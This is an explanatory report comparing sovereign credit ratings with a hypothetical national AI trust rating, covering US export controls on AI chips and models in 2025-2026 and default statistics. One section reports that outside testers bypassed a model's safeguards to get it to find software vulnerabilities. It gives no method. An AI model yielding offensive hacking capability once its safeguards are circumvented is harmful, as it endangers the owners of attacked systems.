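# What sovereign credit ratings teach about rating countries' AI trustworthiness

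## Sovereign credit ratings and the idea of a national AI trust rating

A sovereign credit rating is a published opinion, on a letter scale, of how likely a national government is to repay its debts in full and on time. Three US-based companies, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. Loussouarn and Vasse (2025), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, counted 154 countries with a rating from the three in 2024, of which 111 were emerging or developing economies. Investors consider the ratings when deciding what interest to charge a government, and regulators use them in rules on how much capital insurers must hold.

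Nobody decides access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the chips needed to run them, by a comparable grade of how safely a country would handle it. A government or company that controls the technology has to choose which countries can have it, and a public grade would give that choice a basis that others could inspect. Credit ratings are a well-documented case of outsiders grading governments when large sums depend on the result. Critics fear that raters copy each other, that a downgrade causes the trouble it warned of, that raters favour their own country and its friends, and that rules force investors to act on a grade they may not believe. Whether these fears apply to AI depends on how both kinds of rating work.

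### The scale

S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a borrower's credit rating as a forward-looking opinion of its "capacity and willingness" to meet its financial commitments as they come due. Grades from AA to CCC can carry a plus or minus sign. One step on the resulting scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch.

| S&P grade | Borrower's capacity to pay | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong | Investment grade |
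| AA | Very strong | Investment grade |
| A | Strong, somewhat more exposed to bad conditions | Investment grade |
| BBB | Adequate, but bad conditions are more likely to weaken it | Investment grade, down to BBB- |
| BB | Faces major uncertainties, less vulnerable in the near term than lower grades | Speculative, from BB+ down |
| B | Sufficient for now, likely to suffer in bad conditions | Speculative |
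| CCC | Vulnerable now, dependent on favourable conditions | Speculative |
| CC | S&P expects default as a virtual certainty | Speculative |
| SD, D | In default on some debts (SD) or on substantially all (D) | Default |

Fitch uses much the same letters as S&P. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on, and its Baa3 is equivalent to BBB-. The step from BBB- to BB+ is one notch like any other, but many rules treat BBB- as the lowest acceptable rating for debt.

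Agencies also indicate where a grade may be heading. An S&P outlook (positive, negative, stable or developing) covers up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and generally up to one year for the rest. A watch notice, which S&P calls CreditWatch, covers a shorter period and usually follows an event, such as a referendum, whose effect analysts are still assessing. Neither commits the agency. S&P can change a rating with a stable outlook overnight if circumstances warrant it, and a negative outlook may not lead to a downgrade.

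According to S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019), a sovereign rating concerns only debts to commercial creditors. It does not cover a government's willingness to repay the International Monetary Fund or another government, though S&P does consider how those debts affect the government's ability to pay its bondholders. Markets have nonetheless used sovereign ratings as a stand-in for the general risk of doing business in a country, which S&P warns the ratings may understate or overstate.

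### How a committee reaches a grade

Governments are unusual debtors. Moody's published rating method, *Sovereigns* (2022), points out that a government can raise taxes or cut spending to pay its debts, that no higher authority can force it to pay, and that countries rarely disappear after a default. Repayment is therefore partly a political choice, which is one reason all three agencies add judgements about institutions to their economic figures.

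S&P scores five factors from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest): institutions, the economy, the country's financial position relative to the rest of the world, public finances, and monetary policy. The institutional score includes the openness of official data and what S&P calls the government's "debt repayment culture". Analysts average the institutional and economic scores into one profile and the other three into another. They then find the indicative rating in a table with the two profiles as its axes.

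S&P Global Ratings' *Germany 'AAA/A-1+' Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2026) shows the arithmetic. Germany scored 2 for institutions and 1 for the economy, an average of 1.5. It scored 1 for its external position, 2 for monetary policy, and 3.5 for public finances (the average of 4 for debt growth and 3 for debt burden), an average of about 2.2. These two averages gave an indicative rating of AAA, which the committee left unchanged. The method would have let it move the result by a notch for several reasons, including a catch-all for factors that the table does not fully capture. Larger moves need a listed cause, such as extremely weak access to foreign currency.

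Moody's allows its analysts more latitude. Its scorecard combines economic strength, institutions, fiscal strength and susceptibility to sudden events into a range three notches wide, and the final rating often falls inside that range. Moody's scores political, liquidity, banking and external risks separately, and the most serious of them sets the whole score for susceptibility to sudden events. Fitch runs 17 indicators through a statistical model, then discloses how many notches its analysts added or subtracted and why. Loussouarn and Vasse prefer Fitch's approach to that of Moody's and S&P, which often blend figures and judgement within a single component, making it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a grade is judgement.

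Rating agencies base some of their judgement on other organisations' assessments. To score institutions, Moody's draws on the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, annual measures of qualities such as the rule of law and control of corruption. *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments* (Kelly, 2025) argues that all three agencies rely heavily on these indicators despite significant weaknesses in the indicators' method, and proposes a more timely index of trust in countries. Kelly's index is for credit, but anyone grading how well a country supervises AI would also be tempted to borrow an existing governance score.

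Analysts do not decide ratings alone. According to United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guidance, a Moody's analyst uses the scorecard to reach a proposed rating and takes it to a committee. At S&P, the lead analyst recommends a rating, the chair confirms that members had the information in time and lets each voting member speak, and then the committee votes. The update on Germany includes the scores and the reasoning but not the vote count.

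### Who pays the agencies

Three of the ten registered rating firms dominate the market. At the end of 2023, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2025), S&P had 55% of all outstanding ratings of government securities, Moody's 34% and Fitch 10%. These shares are only a rough guide to ratings of national governments, because the category includes many American municipal bonds. Across all types of debt, the three firms took 91.9% of the industry's revenue.

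Most of that money comes from the borrowers whose debt the agencies rate, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Gibert (2020) describes it in *Solicited Versus Unsolicited Ratings*. The borrower asks for a rating and pays a fee whatever the result, and European law forbids an agency to tie the fee to the grade. A borrower unsure of the result can first buy a confidential preliminary rating, then decide whether to seek a public one. The worry is that agencies will rate paying customers too favorably. This worry is less direct for governments, whose fees make up a negligible share of agency revenue. Loussouarn and Vasse see the risk instead in an agency's wider business in a country, noting that the United States supplied 52% of Moody's revenue and 60% of S&P's in 2023. They concede that a resulting bias would be hard to demonstrate.

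Agencies also issue unsolicited ratings, which the borrower neither requests nor pays for. S&P's rating of Germany is unsolicited and has a "U" beside the grade. European rules require the label. Klusak, Alsakka and ap Gwilym report in *Does the disclosure of unsolicited sovereign rating status affect bank ratings?* that S&P disclosed the status of its ratings of 13 countries in February 2011.

Since 2011, S&P's unsolicited ratings of governments have averaged 2.3 points higher than its solicited ones on Gibert's scale from 0 to 21. Among banks and other financial firms, unsolicited ratings are 2.8 points lower on average, as one might expect if agencies used harsh grades to press borrowers to become customers. Gibert attributes the higher government ratings to selection. In Gibert's model, a weak borrower that fears a bad public grade pays for the confidential service, which also protects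 it from an unsolicited rating, so the borrowers left to receive unsolicited ratings are the strong ones. A difference between averages therefore does not by itself show that an agency treats paying and non-paying governments differently.

### Three uses of a rating, and where the four failures come from

The most obvious use of a rating is to inform lenders. Most lenders will not study the public finances of 154 countries, and a grade summarizes the work of people who have. How much new information a change of grade gives lenders depends on what they already knew. Binici, Hutchison and Miao (2020) note that a downgrade should have an especially limited effect when an outlook or watch notice has already warned the market.

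A rating can also coordinate investors. Suppose a government owes 100 this year, has 40 in reserves and must borrow the other 60. A lender can lend safely if the others do, but if it expects them to hold back, it has reason to hold back too, because the government would run short. With the same finances, the government could repay or default, depending on what lenders expect of one another. Because a downgrade is public and every lender knows the others have seen it, it can move them all at once even if it contains no new information.

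Rules and contracts may also require some action when a rating crosses a threshold. In the United States, the association of state insurance regulators, the NAIC, uses ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond. Its only test for accepting an agency's ratings was that the agency had registered with the SEC. The SEC reports that in late 2024 the NAIC acknowledged this might amount to "blind reliance" and began looking for a way to check whether the ratings were reasonable. Bond prices tend to change sharply at the investment-grade threshold. S&P Global Ratings' *The Cost Of A Notch* (2024), a study of company bonds, describes a clear historical premium there, although it had narrowed by that year.

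Herding occurs when raters follow one another's decisions instead of judging independently, and it makes ratings less informative. A rival's grade is evidence, but a rater who defers to it adds no information for a reader who thinks there are now two opinions. Agreement alone does not establish herding. Deutsche Finanzagentur's *Ratings of the Federal Republic of Germany*, a page kept by the German government's debt manager, lists six agencies that all give the country their top grade, which may be because Germany deserves it.

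Bias is also a failure of information. Loussouarn and Vasse use the word only for deviations that are subjective, systematic and wrong. This definition is useful because it excludes honest judgement that departs from a model. Home bias matters most here. It occurs when a rater gives its own country, or countries close to it, better grades than their measured condition explains.

A downgrade is self-fulfilling when its consequences make the lower rating correct. This happens mainly through coordination, as in the example of the government that owes 100, but triggers can also cause it by forcing investors to sell. Mechanical reliance, which comes only from triggers, means that people act because a rating crossed a line, whatever they think of the borrower. It creates cliff effects, in which a one-notch change in a rating brings a large change in treatment.

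The failures can make one another worse. A biased grade does much more harm to a government when its lenders must act on it than when they can read it sceptically.

### What a national AI trust rating would be

Suppose an organization published a grade for how safely each country would handle frontier AI, and that grade determined what access the country got. The answers to four questions would define such a rating.

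A private company, paid by the countries it grades or by AI suppliers, could issue a national AI trust rating. The government of a supplying country could also issue one, but it would be grading its own allies and rivals. The United States already sorts countries for access to AI chips, though without a published trust grade. An international organisation is a third option, but sovereign credit ratings offer no model for this. Loussouarn and Vasse observe that no international agency has a mandate to evaluate states in a politically independent way for the benefit of private actors.

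What conduct does it grade? Four kinds seem the natural candidates:

- chip diversion, in which chips sold to an approved buyer end up with a forbidden one;
- theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it;
- misuse of AI from within the country, for instance in cyberattacks, whether by criminals or by the state;
- domestic oversight, meaning the laws a country has for AI and the inspectors it employs to enforce them.

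The four differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can observe them. Diversion leaves shipping records and missing hardware. A stolen copy of a model leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. Laws are easy to read, but it is much harder to find out whether anybody enforces them. A single letter grade covering all four would need weights, and somebody would have to defend those weights.

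The grade might govern whether a country can buy chips, hold model weights inside its borders, or use a model that stays on servers abroad. These carry different risks, so a country could reasonably qualify for remote use but not for weights. The simplest arrangement would set cutoffs on the scale and divide countries into access tiers, with the same terms for every country in a tier. That would make the rating a trigger from its first day. Alternatively, a supplier could treat the grade as one consideration among several.

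A national AI trust rating needs rules for how it can change. These must settle how often raters review a country, what evidence can prompt a downgrade between reviews, whether a warning comes first, whether the country can reply, and what it must do to recover its rating. They must also cover what happens to access already given, because a supplier can switch off a remote service in a day but cannot easily retrieve a warehouse of chips.

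### How far the two ratings resemble each other

A sovereign credit rating and a national AI trust rating would both be an outsider's forecast of how a state will behave when no court can readily compel it. The distinction between capacity and willingness carries over almost unchanged. One government may want to stop smugglers but lack the customs officers, while another has the officers and chooses not to act. Both kinds of rater need data that the government itself largely controls, and both must turn figures and judgement into a position on a scale. People will want to tie rules to either rating, and they are likely to treat it as a measure of a country's general standing, which neither would measure.

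The differences are at least as important. A government that sells bonds has many lenders, and a public signal can coordinate them because they cannot all consult one another. By contrast, only a few companies supply the most advanced chips and models, and a few governments hold authority over them. They can talk to each other directly, or one government can decide for all of its companies.

A lender who doubts a BB government can also charge it more interest, and this extra interest, called the spread, rises or falls by small amounts as opinion shifts. Access to AI is more like a permission that a supplier grants or refuses. A supplier can set quotas or conditions such as inspections instead of refusing outright, but no market adjusts these continuously, and a rejected country cannot get access simply by offering to pay more.

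The event that an AI trust rating predicts is also far less definite than default. S&P defines default in detail. If a contract sets no grace period, for example, S&P lowers an ordinary bond to D after a missed payment unless it expects the money within five business days. Debt restructurings need more judgement, but people can generally agree afterwards on which governments defaulted, and so can check the ratings against the outcomes. A breach of trust over AI has no such definition. One smuggled shipment might count, or only a pattern of them, or only a pattern that officials tolerated, and the supplier and the accused country would have good reason to disagree. Some breaches would also never be discovered.

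Credit ratings and AI trust ratings also differ in who bears the loss when a rating is wrong. A lender who trusts the wrong government loses its own money, which gives it a reason to question a generous rating. A chip supplier that trusts the wrong country has already been paid, and the harm may fall on a third country that had no part in the sale.

A government can function without a credit rating, and roughly fifty countries have none. Gibert's model assumes that lenders prefer an unrated borrower to one with a poor grade, because some unrated borrowers are good risks. If access to AI depended on a grade, whoever wrote the rules would have to decide how to treat unrated countries. For countries that no rater had yet examined, that decision would matter as much as the rating scale itself.

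## How the United States sorted countries' access to AI in 2025 and 2026

American companies design the strongest AI chips and sell access to the strongest models, so the US government has more say than any other over which countries get them. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it changed the terms repeatedly, and for eighteen days it barred all foreigners from two models. The closest it came to publishing grades was a January 2025 rule that divided the world into three groups and set out how a country could get into the best one.

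### The AI Diffusion Rule

That rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It covered advanced chips and the weights of "closed" models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would need a licence to send either anywhere in the world. BIS then relaxed that requirement by country group.

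| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there that certify compliance | No licence for companies based there that meet security conditions |
| Middle | Every country in neither of the other groups | Small orders need no licence; BIS would normally approve larger ones up to a national cap | Presumed refusal, except for partner-country companies operating there |
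| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |

BIS set the cap in "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed that can be added up across chips. Each middle country could have 790 million points in total through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. Every country in the group had the same cap, whether it was as small as Luxembourg or as large as India.

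A partner country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its firms had to work in an "ecosystem" that would lead them to use AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The first requirement resembles something a trust rating would grade, but the second is partly about friendship with the United States, so a country could fail it even if it guarded its chips well.

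BIS named the countries that passed but published no findings on any country, whether it passed or failed. Spain was on the list and Portugal was not, and Portuguese officials could not learn from the rule which test their country had failed. The result was a cliff effect, in which a Spanish company could buy without a licence once it had certified compliance, while Portuguese buyers had to share a national cap.

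A middle country had two ways to get more chips. Its government could promise to protect them in line with US security interests, and BIS could then raise the country's cap to as much as 1,580 million points, double the original. Or a data centre company could submit to an intensive review, accept security conditions and receive its own allowance, which rose each quarter to 5,064 million points in 2027. BIS set this level to keep the company about a year behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. One approved company could hold more than three times what its country could get through a government promise, which suggests that BIS relied more on inspecting companies than on trusting governments.

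The rule did not restrict remote use of AI models. BIS argued that controlling the physical location of chips and model weights would let people everywhere keep using the best models through apps and APIs.

### Twenty-two months on the books

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but most of the new requirements never bound anyone. That month BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Industry, partners and allies had all protested, and BIS itself objected to, among other things, the diplomatic cost of reducing dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

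Countries in the middle group escaped their caps and the partners lost an advantage because of an American election, not because of anything either group had done.

The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. A year later, some were asking whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence for the most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did, because the requirement dated from November 2023 and had only been moved into the Diffusion Rule.

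The terms for the bottom group also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published exactly one year after the Diffusion Rule, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, although China had not become more trusted in any sense that a safety rating would capture.

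### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most powerful models to the government before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the order because the threshold a model must meet to be covered is classified.

A week later the American company Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

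On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

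Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, which came from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to the administration, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other testers had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking ability of the stronger model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had written.

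Both accounts come from interested parties, but Anthropic published a list of the models it had compared, which others could check. It also trained a new safeguard filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small set of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording leaves unclear whether the new filter had reduced the danger or the danger had always been small.

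The United States lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models on the condition that the company look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short of these commitments.

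This episode sorted people by whether they were American rather than by country. For eighteen days, a user in London was treated the same as a user in Beijing, although the Diffusion Rule had counted the United Kingdom among the partners. The dispute was over one company's safeguards, and foreign governments neither caused it nor were parties to the settlement. Even a perfect trust grade would not have spared a country unless the order had made an exception for high grades. The one kind of access that BIS had left open in 2025 was also the one the government closed fastest. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users.

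Like Anthropic, OpenAI faced limits. Sobhan reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

### How other countries responded

Some European lawmakers said that Washington had shown it held a "kill switch". Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met that month in Evian, France, where Trump and the heads of AI companies joined European leaders. There was talk of access for "trusted partners", a term the June executive order also used for the outsiders who would see a new model after the US government. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the order to Anthropic, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. RUSI asked who would set any tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those placed in a lower tier could do about it, but these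 questions went unanswered.

Countries also plan to build their own models. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, with proposals on open-source software and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI lists similar efforts in Latin America, Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The June order did not cause most of these. Latam-GPT, the Latin American project, was announced in February. RUSI argues that the cut-off strengthened the case for such projects, and that it may push poorer countries towards models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

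If that happens, a low trust rating could achieve less. A government that expects to lose access can arrange to need less of it, and a model it has downloaded comes with no inspections and no supplier to cut it off. It is less clear how far countries can do without the most advanced American models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a workshop it held with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 17 June, finds a wide gap between national strategies and the ability to carry them out, because many projects have no clear funding or lack technical expertise. It separates uses for which a "good enough" model will do from those that need the best one. A threat to withhold access matters mainly for uses that need the best model.

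### Access in return for promises

The workshop took place five days into the suspension. Its participants discussed a bargain called assured access, in which the United States would guarantee a country the use of frontier AI for certain high-end purposes, and the country would make commitments on safety and security in return. A trust rating would fit this arrangement most naturally, since somebody would have to judge whether the country was keeping its commitments. The Diffusion Rule had included a small version of this bargain, an offer to double a cap in return for assurances, but BIS dropped enforcement before it was clear whether governments would accept.

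The memo questions the idea, mainly because many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It argues that without that trust, assurances matter less than leverage, meaning each side's ability to hurt the other if the deal fails. India has data that American companies want and Brazil has energy, but it is unclear what a country with nothing comparable would bargain with. A country can also lose its leverage by using it even once, because the supplier then has a reason to go elsewhere.

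The parties may also want different things. Officials in many emerging economies and middle powers worry about depending on foreign companies, and the catastrophic risks that American safety commitments address seem remote to them. The memo suggests this could change once powerful models spread and begin to cause damage across borders. For now, a rating based on the American list of dangers would grade many governments on matters they consider secondary.

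Many also doubted that the US government has the planning and capacity for such a complex strategy. Credit ratings partly address the trust problem because the agency that grades a borrower is not the lender. In an assured-access deal run from Washington, the same government would write the terms, judge compliance and be able to cut off access.

Some countries got better terms by negotiation or reclassification. In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates moved into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that BIS had exempted from the main chip restrictions before 2025. Qatar has its own chip agreement with Washington. Both are rich Gulf states that can afford large data centres, which fits the workshop's view that bargains go to countries with something to offer. Outsiders cannot tell from a change of list how much of an upgrade reflects better control of chips and how much reflects a valuable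 relationship.

The United States also changed its terms for close allies. The Trump administration at some point asked American developers not to share new models before release with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and later withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in October 2026 (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters gave no reason for either decision, and the White House and the companies did not immediately comment. The institute is among the foreign bodies best placed to find flaws in American models, so the request restricted the kind of safety work that a trust rating would presumably reward.

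### The November 2026 licence rule

On 16 November, as Trump left for a trip that included meeting Xi Jinping in China, his administration issued a rule, effective 19 November, to restrict China's use of the best AI chips in other countries' data centres. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) names Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese companies had been training models on such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting it.

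Part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million points of computing, roughly 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

In the other part, citing the risk of diversion, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the same document formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

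All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. A Malaysian-owned data centre company would have faced a national quota on paper in January 2025, no enforced licence requirement from that May, and a licence for every covered purchase from November 2026. An American company building next door would be exempt from that last requirement. The grade, if one calls it that, applied to the country, but the buyer's nationality decided who was affected. Brazil's place on the list is also awkward for the assured-access idea, since the June workshop had identified it as a country with something to trade.

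What the five had done wrong is debatable. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes the measure as closing a loophole that Chinese firms had used, which implies that the rules had allowed what they did. BIS takes a stricter view of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies rented computing from abroad, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those arrangements contestable. A rater would have to settle such disputes before marking a country down for diversion.

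Singapore's government replied within a day. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that the country does not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to the reputations of the countries concerned, but also saw a chance to tighten oversight of data centres. Singapore's quick defence of its reputation suggests that being named hurts a country even without a score.

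More restrictions may follow. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that members of Congress want to put several export control measures into the annual defence bill.

### Sorting without a score

| Decision | Who decided | Public criteria | Notice | Reason given | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS, after consulting other departments and intelligence agencies | Two tests for partners; a list | Four months before compliance | Theft, diversion, keeping the US lead in AI | Public comment; talks between governments about a larger cap |
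| End of enforcement, May 2025 | BIS | None for what would replace it | None | Burden on companies, harm to diplomacy | None needed by the countries it freed |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | None | None | National security, without details | Private talks with the company |
| Request not to share models with Britain's institute | Trump administration | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
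| Licence rule, November 2026 | Treasury and National Security Council, through BIS | A size threshold for data centres; a list of countries | Three days, or 90 for data centres already serving Chinese customers | Diversion to China | Public comment until 19 January 2027; licence applications |

Neither published rule was opened to public comment before it took effect. In 2025 BIS noted that export control law exempts it from the usual duty to consult first. A guaranteed warning period might have changed the June episode in particular, when Anthropic had no time to build a way to check nationality.

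Both rules are fairly clearly meant to keep advanced computing from China, and American leadership in AI is also an explicit aim of the 2025 rule. In November, the concern about China decided the treatment of countries that stood out mainly for hosting data centres popular with Chinese companies. How well a country's own government handles AI mattered only where it affected the risk of diversion. Other conduct that a trust rating might grade, such as a state's misuse of AI or the quality of its domestic oversight, played no visible part in placing any country.

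If Washington issued trust ratings, the grades would probably follow the same aims, and it could drop them as quickly as it dropped the Diffusion Rule. An outside rater might be steadier, but the June order shows that its grades would matter little if the government that controls the supply did not feel bound by them.

None of this shows whether a published rating would predict anything. Raters are judged by comparing their forecasts with what happened, and the United States made no such forecasts about particular countries. Nobody has published comparable figures on diversion for the five countries named in November and for others such as India or Poland, so we can't check whether the five were the riskiest. The eighteen partners of 2025 had the nearest thing to a top grade, but BIS stopped enforcing the rule before the quotas that set them apart had limited anyone. There is therefore no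 evidence of whether chips were safer in a partner such as Spain than in Portugal.

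## Default records: how well sovereign ratings predict

Credit agencies have published sovereign ratings for decades, and enough governments have since defaulted to test how well those ratings predict default. Washington's sorting of countries, by contrast, produced no testable forecasts. The agencies rank governments by risk rather well but are worse at giving early warning, and economists disagree about how much ratings add to what bond prices already show.

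### Default rates by grade

S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Sovereign Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers ratings of governments' foreign-currency debt from 1975 to 2024. For each grade, S&P takes the governments that held it at the start of a year, counts how many defaulted over the following years, and averages the results over all starting years.

| Grade at the start | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
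|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| BBB | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| BB | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| B | 2.6% | 17.4% | 30.8% |
| CCC and CC | 31.3% | 49.2% | 60.7% |
| All investment grade | 0.04% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| All speculative grade | 3.3% | 13.4% | 23.5% |

Default risk rises unevenly down the rating scale. The five-year default rate is 2.4% for BBB, 3.7% for BB and 17.4% for B. Many rules change at the line between BBB- and BB+, but the default rate rises much more a few notches further down. Anyone setting cutoffs on an AI trust scale could put them in the wrong place too, because nobody knows where risk climbs on a new scale until incidents have occurred.

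Rating agencies rank borrowers by risk instead of stating probabilities of default, as Kiff explains in *Sovereign credit ratings*. A BB grade means more risk than BBB and less than B, and a bad decade could raise the default rate of all three without making the ranking wrong. A lender who wants a probability has to estimate it from past default records and assume that future defaults will follow a similar pattern.

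The numbers behind the upper grades are also small. S&P lists 53 foreign-currency defaults, all since 1999, by only 29 governments. Greece, Cyprus and Barbados had all held A grades before they defaulted. Even with three decades of data, the defaults of these three countries push the ten-year default rate for A governments (3.8%) above the rate for BBB governments (2.7%) in S&P's separate record for local-currency debt, although A is the higher grade.

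### The accuracy ratio

Analysts measure the quality of a ranking with the accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio. To calculate it, they order all the ratings from worst to best and find the share of defaulters at or below each grade. Over one year, grades of CCC and CC made up 2.2% of S&P's sovereign ratings and 52% of defaults. Grades of B- and below made up 7.6% of ratings and 79% of defaults, and grades of BBB- and below made up 45% of ratings and all of the defaults.

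These pairs form a curve when plotted. Random ratings would give a straight diagonal, since the worst-rated tenth of governments would have about a tenth of the defaults. Perfect ratings would put all the defaults in the worst-rated 1.3%, the share of governments that default in an average year. The accuracy ratio is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the diagonal, so random ratings score 0 and perfect ones score 1. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the two areas are about 0.445 and 0.494, which gives a ratio of 0.90.

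A one-year ratio of 0.90 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of governments, one that defaulted within the year and one that did not, the chance that the defaulter had the lower grade is (1 + 0.90) / 2, or 95%, counting a tie as half. The ratio falls to 0.81 over three years, 0.77 over five and 0.71 over ten. The chance of ranking the pair correctly is about 86% at ten years. Kiff, Nowak and Schumacher (2012), in *Are Rating Agencies Powerful?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, likewise found that the major agencies rank governments' default risk reasonably well.

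The one-year figure somewhat overstates how well the agencies predict default. Of the 53 defaults, 24 were by governments that had defaulted before, and S&P treats a government that emerges from default as a new borrower, often with a very low grade. Argentina emerged from one default on 30 August 2019 and defaulted again on 20 December. S&P rated it CCC- in between, which was correct but took little foresight. The ratio also measures only how well the grades rank governments by risk, so it would hardly change if the default rate doubled for every grade.

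### Late and steep downgrades

Among governments that had a rating a year before a foreign-currency default, all but Russia were already speculative grade. S&P rated Russia BBB- a year before its default in April 2022. Ratings gave less warning three years ahead, when Indonesia, Uruguay, Greece, Cyprus and Russia were all investment grade, and Cyprus was A+. Three of the five defaulted in the East Asian and euro area crises.

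Once agencies reacted, they sometimes moved very fast. Uruguay held BBB- until 13 February 2002, and S&P took seven further rating actions before the country defaulted in May 2003. S&P Global Ratings finds that 78.5% of changes within a single year were of one notch, and most of those were upgrades. Among larger moves, downgrades far outnumber upgrades.

S&P's explanation is that bad shocks arrive faster than improvements. Kiff also points to the agencies' preference for stable ratings, which leads them to hold a grade through troubles that look temporary and then cut it sharply when they change their minds. Counting downgrades cannot separate the two explanations, and both are probably right. Kiff, Nowak and Schumacher saw failures of rating stability in the 2008 global financial crisis and concluded that a rating should reflect how a borrower would cope in a stress scenario, and that regulators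 should demand stricter validation of ratings used to set banks' capital.

*To err is human* (Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer, 2011) compares the grades that four American agencies gave to foreign governments between the world wars with bond yields and later defaults. The agencies did not react until the debt crisis of the 1930s had begun.

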